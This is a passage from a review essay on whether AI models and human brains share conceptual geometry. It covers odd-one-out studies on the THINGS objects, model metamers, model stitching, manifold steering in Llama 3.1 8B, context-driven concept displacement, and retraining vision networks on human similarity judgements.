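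f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant.

Suppose dogs appear in 10 per cent of scenes, leads in 2 per cent, and both together in 1.5 per cent. Chance alone would put them together in 0.2 per cent of scenes, so they appear together 7.5 times as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. Suppose that in another place dogs run free and people use leads for goats. Dogs and leads are just as common there but appear together only as often as chance predicts, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A perfect learner of scenes from the second place would put "dog" and "lead" further apart, although the dogs are the same in both places.

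The formula fixes only relations among the data, not the objects that caused the data, and a reader who had only the table of similarities would face Newman's problem. *Reality and Practice* concludes that the Platonic picture doesn't follow from the mathematics. It proposes an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the meaning of a word lies largely in how people use it. On this view, language and photographs agree because the same people produce both, in a physical world that limits what they can do. The geometry would change as their practices change.

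Huh and colleagues could answer that events in the world determine what occurs together, so a model of what occurs together is partly a model of those events. This is true, but the example with the leads shows that it's a model of the world as someone sampled it. The difference between the world and the sample matters most for things that depend on human customs, and much less for the fact that unsupported objects fall.

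### A capable system without human data

These views make different predictions about a capable system that had learned nothing from people.

| View | What the system's geometry should be like | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Much like ours, apart from random errors | Capable systems that keep differing from us in the same way |
| Umwelt Representation Hypothesis | Like ours only where its senses, goals and surroundings overlap with ours | A close match where the overlap is small |
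| Relational reading | A reflection of what occurs together in its own data and activities | A match that the two sets of co-occurrences can't explain |

None of the experiments described here is such a test. Among AI models, the networks trained on satellite and cell images come closest, but people built the satellites and microscopes, chose the subjects and designed the networks. The networks also couldn't act, so they had no practices of their own. Their partial match with early visual areas fits all three views. Macaques learn without human text and can act, but their bodies are too similar to ours for such a test.

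A better test would use an agent that explores a world through unfamiliar senses, such as echolocation, with goals that no human shares. Researchers would need to give the agent and people the same objects, rather than the same pictures, and compare the distances both between and within broad categories. Bosch and colleagues call for models with other senses, training goals and bodies, which would be a step toward this test.

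### Finding human concepts inside a model

Whether shared geometry indicates shared meaning matters in practice to researchers who want AI systems to do what people intend. They would like to look inside a model to find out what it represents about harm or honesty, for example, and use that representation to specify a goal. This is much easier if the model has a concept that closely corresponds to the human one. Some of these researchers hope it will because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has natural divisions that any capable learner would discover.

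The evidence from vision gives this hope some support for categories such as animals, food and faces, but little for honesty, which has no typical appearance. Someone who searched only for familiar concepts could also miss a large part of how a model sorts things. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions people could interpret most easily were those that many models share, and that people could not interpret most of the least shared ones. Yet the least shared dimensions accounted for just as much of a model's similarities.

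## Whether shared geometry carries over to judgement and behaviour

If meaning lies partly in use, as conceptual role theories hold, two systems that mean the same things should make similar judgements, handle new cases alike and make similar mistakes. Comparing the distances between representations in each system does not test this, because a system need not use those distances when it judges or acts. Researchers have therefore compared the judgements of models and people, built stimuli that expose differences between the two, and altered models' representations to see whether the models' behaviour changes.

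### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context for comparing any two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk.

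Most studies use the 1,854 objects of the THINGS collection, which runs from "aardvark" to "zucchini". These make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and 12,340 people have judged 4.7 million of them. To generalise to the rest, researchers give each object i a vector xᵢ and adjust the vectors until they predict the recorded choices. The probability that someone pairs i with j and leaves out k is

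p = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The numbers in a vector cannot be negative, and the method pushes most of them towards zero. Each dimension therefore tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as how strongly an object relates to food. Guessing would predict a third of individual choices, and even a perfect model would predict only about two thirds, because people often disagree.

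In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two models 4.7 million triplets of objects. Gemini Pro Vision received pictures, as people had, while ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and definitions. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 already known for people. Forty-two of Gemini's dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 31 of ChatGPT's.

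The human, ChatGPT and Gemini sets all had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The human set also had dimensions for red, white, black and several shapes. ChatGPT had none for colour or shape, and Gemini had some for shape but none for red or black. ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions comes partly from its input, since a definition of an object seldom mentions the colour of the one in the picture. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables and frozen treats, for example.

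Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain responses from four NSD participants. In an RSA across the brain, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60 per cent as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85 per cent. With a fitted encoding model, which can reweight the dimensions, the figures rose to 90 per cent for ChatGPT and nearly 100 per cent for Gemini.

### When a model's distances and its answers disagree

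For two open models, Du and colleagues could compare the distances between each model's internal representations with its answers. For 48 objects, they correlated three tables of similarities: one from the model's choices, one from the cosine similarities of its representations, and one from people's choices.

| Model | Internal similarities with the model's own choices | Internal similarities with people's choices | Model's choices with people's choices |
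|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, text only | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL, text and images | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Qwen2-VL's judgements of objects were much closer to people's than its internal similarities would suggest. Those similarities also predicted its own choices poorly. The measure may be at fault, because cosine similarity weights all the active directions in a layer, while the model may use only some of them to answer a particular question.

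A model's answers can also imply different geometries depending on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how similar people and a language model took concepts to be, using lists of features, odd-one-out choices and direct ratings of pairs. People's three sets of similarities agreed well with one another. The similarities from the model's feature lists and odd-one-out choices explained between 69 and 89 per cent of the variation in the human ones, whichever task those came from, but those from its direct ratings explained only 14 to 51 per cent. If a concept is supposed to play one role across many tasks, this inconsistency counts against the model having the human concept, though newer models may be more consistent.

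Newer language models do not necessarily match people's judgements either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) predicted people's odd-one-out choices from the representations of Llama 3 70B, with accuracy below the estimated ceiling of 67.7 per cent.

### The same choice for different reasons

Two systems can make the same choice based on different properties. For example, a person and a network might both describe objects by how animal-like and how furry they are, but the person might give more weight to animal-likeness and the network to furriness.

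| Object | Person (animal, furry) | Network (animal, furry) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Wolf | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Goldfish | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fur coat | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Given a dog, a wolf and a car, the person and the network each pick the car as the odd one out with a probability of 0.99. Given a dog, a goldfish and a fur coat, the person picks the coat and the network picks the goldfish, each with a probability of 0.94. A test that contained only triplets of the first kind would show almost perfect agreement.

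Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The RSA correlation between the two was 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80.

Raters who did not know which dimensions came from people classed most of the human ones as semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual or a mixture of visual and semantic. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in content. The network's "animal" dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by treating a cage as a sign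 of an animal.

Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions mattered to each choice by removing them one at a time and recording how much the predicted probability of that choice changed. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different dimensions. The visual bias also appeared in the other networks they tested, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as pictures.

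VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so the researchers calculated its choices from the dot products of its activations. These choices are therefore another description of its geometry, and can't show whether that geometry affects the network's behaviour.

Mahner and colleagues later compared 162 vision models and found that dimensions shared by many networks predict human judgement better than less common ones. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of people's odd-one-out choices, and the other half 37 per cent. Both figures are closer to the 33 per cent expected from guessing than to the human ceiling.

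### Pictures that only the network recognises

Most comparisons use ordinary photographs, and a network and a person may agree on these even though they rely on different properties. Jenelle Feather and colleagues built stimuli to reveal such differences in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In the study of colour, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. Similarly, a model metamer is a stimulus that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

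To make one, the researchers start with noise, x, and repeatedly adjust it to reduce

‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖²

where x₀ is a natural picture or sound and h gives the activations at the chosen stage. If x₀ is a photograph of a dog, the finished metamer has almost the same representation as the photograph from that stage onwards, so the network also classifies it as a dog. People then try to name what they see or hear.

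People often could not recognise metamers from the late stages of a network, and many looked like noise. This happened with networks for vision and hearing, and with networks trained without labels. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and their accuracy was a good predictor of people's accuracy. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore.

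RSA with natural photographs would not reveal this. Suppose we add a dog's metamer to the four-word example. In the network, it has the same position as "dog", but in a person it should be far from all four words. The six distances between the original words can match perfectly even when the distances to the metamer do not. Feather and colleagues likewise found that a model's accuracy at predicting brain responses did not predict how recognisable its metamers would be.

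Metamers are unlike the images the network was trained on, so they are weak evidence about how it represents real dogs. They matter more for the claim that it has the concept of a dog, because a concept also determines what is not a dog. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the difference between networks and people. These experiments predate current multimodal models, which may be insensitive to different changes in an image.

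### Interchangeable networks with different representations

Conversely, systems with different representations can do the same job. Koepke and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues (2025) and Kumar and colleagues (2025) for this point.

Smith and colleagues studied model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a small fitted map. If the combined network still classifies pictures well, researchers often conclude that the two originals represent similar information. But Smith and colleagues successfully stitched together networks that relied on very different features. Stitching worked even when they replaced the first network with random noise, as long as the noise formed a separate cluster for each class.

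This works because a classifier's late layers only need each class to fall in the region they assign to it, and a fitted map can move the clusters there whatever their original arrangement. In the four-word example, it would be enough for the animals to be separable from the vehicles. Successful stitching is therefore evidence that a representation separates the classes, but it provides little evidence about how the representation relates them.

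Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved on a website where people repeatedly selected the pictures they found interesting, while others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce those pictures. Their internal representations were very different even though their outputs were the same. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, changing one weight tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to any of its parts.

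The two skull networks are equivalent if we define conceptual role by outputs alone, but not if internal steps also count. The difference shows as soon as someone alters the networks. Two systems that agree on a fixed set of tests may therefore change differently as they learn something new.

### Steering a model along its own geometry

Intervening on a model's activations tests more directly whether the model uses its geometry. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model what day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages.

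They averaged the model's activations over all the questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day of the week. The points lay in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through them. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, which consisted of the probabilities it gave to each possible answer. When the answer is Friday, for example, the model gives Friday most of the probability and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q as

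d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

and added up small steps of this kind to get distances along the curve.

To steer a model from Tuesday to Friday, researchers replaced its activations with a series of points between those for the two days. One route followed the loop formed by the model's activations for the days of the week, and the other was the straight line that most steering methods use. A straight line between distant days crosses the middle of the loop, where the model's activations do not normally lie.

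| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure from normal outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | above 0.99 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | above 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

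The model's answer moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly. These activations followed the curve much more closely than the straight line did, although the match was weaker for ages.

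This is good evidence that geometry predicts use within one model. It also meets part of Shea's condition for an exploited correspondence, since later processing responds to the order of the days and that order helps the model answer correctly. The evidence also suggests that RSA with straight-line distances can miss structure that a model uses. In the case of ages, the straight-line correlation of 0.36 would have made the link between representation and behaviour look weak.

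The arrangement can also come from a pattern in the prompt, which can make two words neighbours without bringing them closer in meaning. In another task, the researchers placed unrelated words on an invisible five-by-five grid and showed the model long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one. The model's representations took the shape of the grid, and distances along the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs. Steering could change the row while keeping the column the same.

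A test on a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley gives weaker support. The correlation was again 0.99 along the curve, and 0.06 along straight lines, but the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from distances between the network's own activations. The predicted frames are more convincing, because they showed the car moving smoothly uphill when steering followed the curve, but showed cars that were blurred or in unclear positions when it followed the straight line.

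In the language tasks, the model's answers were the concepts under study, so its outputs directly showed their order. Wurgaft and colleagues note that flattery, persuasion or refusing a request may not have such a simple geometry. They did not compare the model with people, so the experiment shows that a model can use its geometry but does not show that people use a similar one in the same way.

### How context moves a concept

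A concept's use depends on context, as the tomato and the wine show, so a single position cannot capture all of it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context moves concepts in 23 language models. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and then into prompts about, for example, a concept's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The displacement of a word w is

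φ(w) = r(w, c) − r(w, c₀)

where r(w, c) is its representation in the new context and r(w, c₀) its representation in the neutral one.

The words moved in largely different directions, with the most common direction accounting for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in their displacements. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours tended to move less.

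To find out whether models share this pattern, Hu and colleagues used one model, A, to predict displacements in another, B. They left out a fifth of the words and estimated how each of these would move in B from the words they had kept:

φ̂_B(w) = Σ s_A(w, v) φ_B(v) / Σ |s_A(w, v)|

Here s_A(w, v) is the cosine similarity between the displacements of w and v in model A. If "dog" and "wolf" move in similar directions in A, the formula predicts that they will also move in similar directions in B, whichever direction "wolf" takes there. These predictions matched the real displacements consistently better than predictions made with shuffled similarities, whose match was close to zero.

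Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had displacements more like those of the reference model, Qwen2.5-32B. The correlation was 0.78 under CKA, compared with a non-significant 0.31 for model size. The researchers say they cannot rule out that more capable models also had better and more similar training data.

AI models and human brains agree more strongly if their concepts change with context in the same way than if they share only one fixed arrangement. This agreement is also closer to what a conceptual role theory requires. But Hu and colleagues measured only representations, not how they are used. A further study could test whether the shift in a model's representation of "tomato" between a context with a table and one with wine predicts which object the model picks as the odd one out, and whether people's choices change in the same way.

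### Training a network on human judgements

If human-like geometry supports human-like use, giving a network that geometry should change how it behaves. Earlier work suggested that size alone would not give a network this geometry. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision model's training images and training goal affected its agreement with people's similarity judgements much more than its size and architecture, which had almost no effect. A linear map fitted to one set of human judgements also improved agreement on two others.

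Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such a map to retrain networks. They began with a large vision model, the teacher, and fitted a map x′ = Wx + b to the THINGS judgements by minimising

L(W, b) + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L measures how badly the mapped representations predict people's choices, including how uncertain those choices are. The second term keeps W close to w̄I, a uniform scaling, where w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries. Uniform scaling leaves every picture's nearest neighbours unchanged, so the penalty protects the detail the teacher has already learned.

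The researchers then used the adjusted teacher to label ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, and trained other vision models to reproduce those labels. To test these models, they collected new human choices at three levels of detail.

| Objects in the triplet | Agreement among people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three broad categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
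| All from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two of one kind and one of another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The models can score higher than the level of agreement among people because they are scored against the majority answer, which individuals do not always give. Before training, most models could distinguish different kinds of object but did not relate broad categories as people do. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar colour or texture, and training moved the lizards closer to other animals.

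Two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models did before this training, and clearly worse than the retrained ones. Adding language was therefore less effective than training on human judgements.

The retrained models' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. For triplets from three broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The researchers had not trained the models on response times, so this is evidence that the models judged more like people and did not just copy their answers.

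The change carried over to other tasks. When the models classified pictures after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The models also performed better when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that often mislead networks but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These photographs test a more ordinary kind of error than metamers do, so the improvement doesn't show that people would now recognise the models' metamers.

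These results come close to the intervention Shea's account requires, because changing the distances changed what the models could do. But retraining changed more than the distances. The models also learned from a large teacher model, which may have passed on other knowledge, so some of the improvement in classification may have little to do with human judgements. The evidence is stronger for similarity judgements. When a retrained model and a comparison model without human alignment disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the retrained one.

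Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their models ignore the context of a similarity judgement, and that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures. The THINGS judgements came from online workers in one English-language study, and the training target combines their answers.
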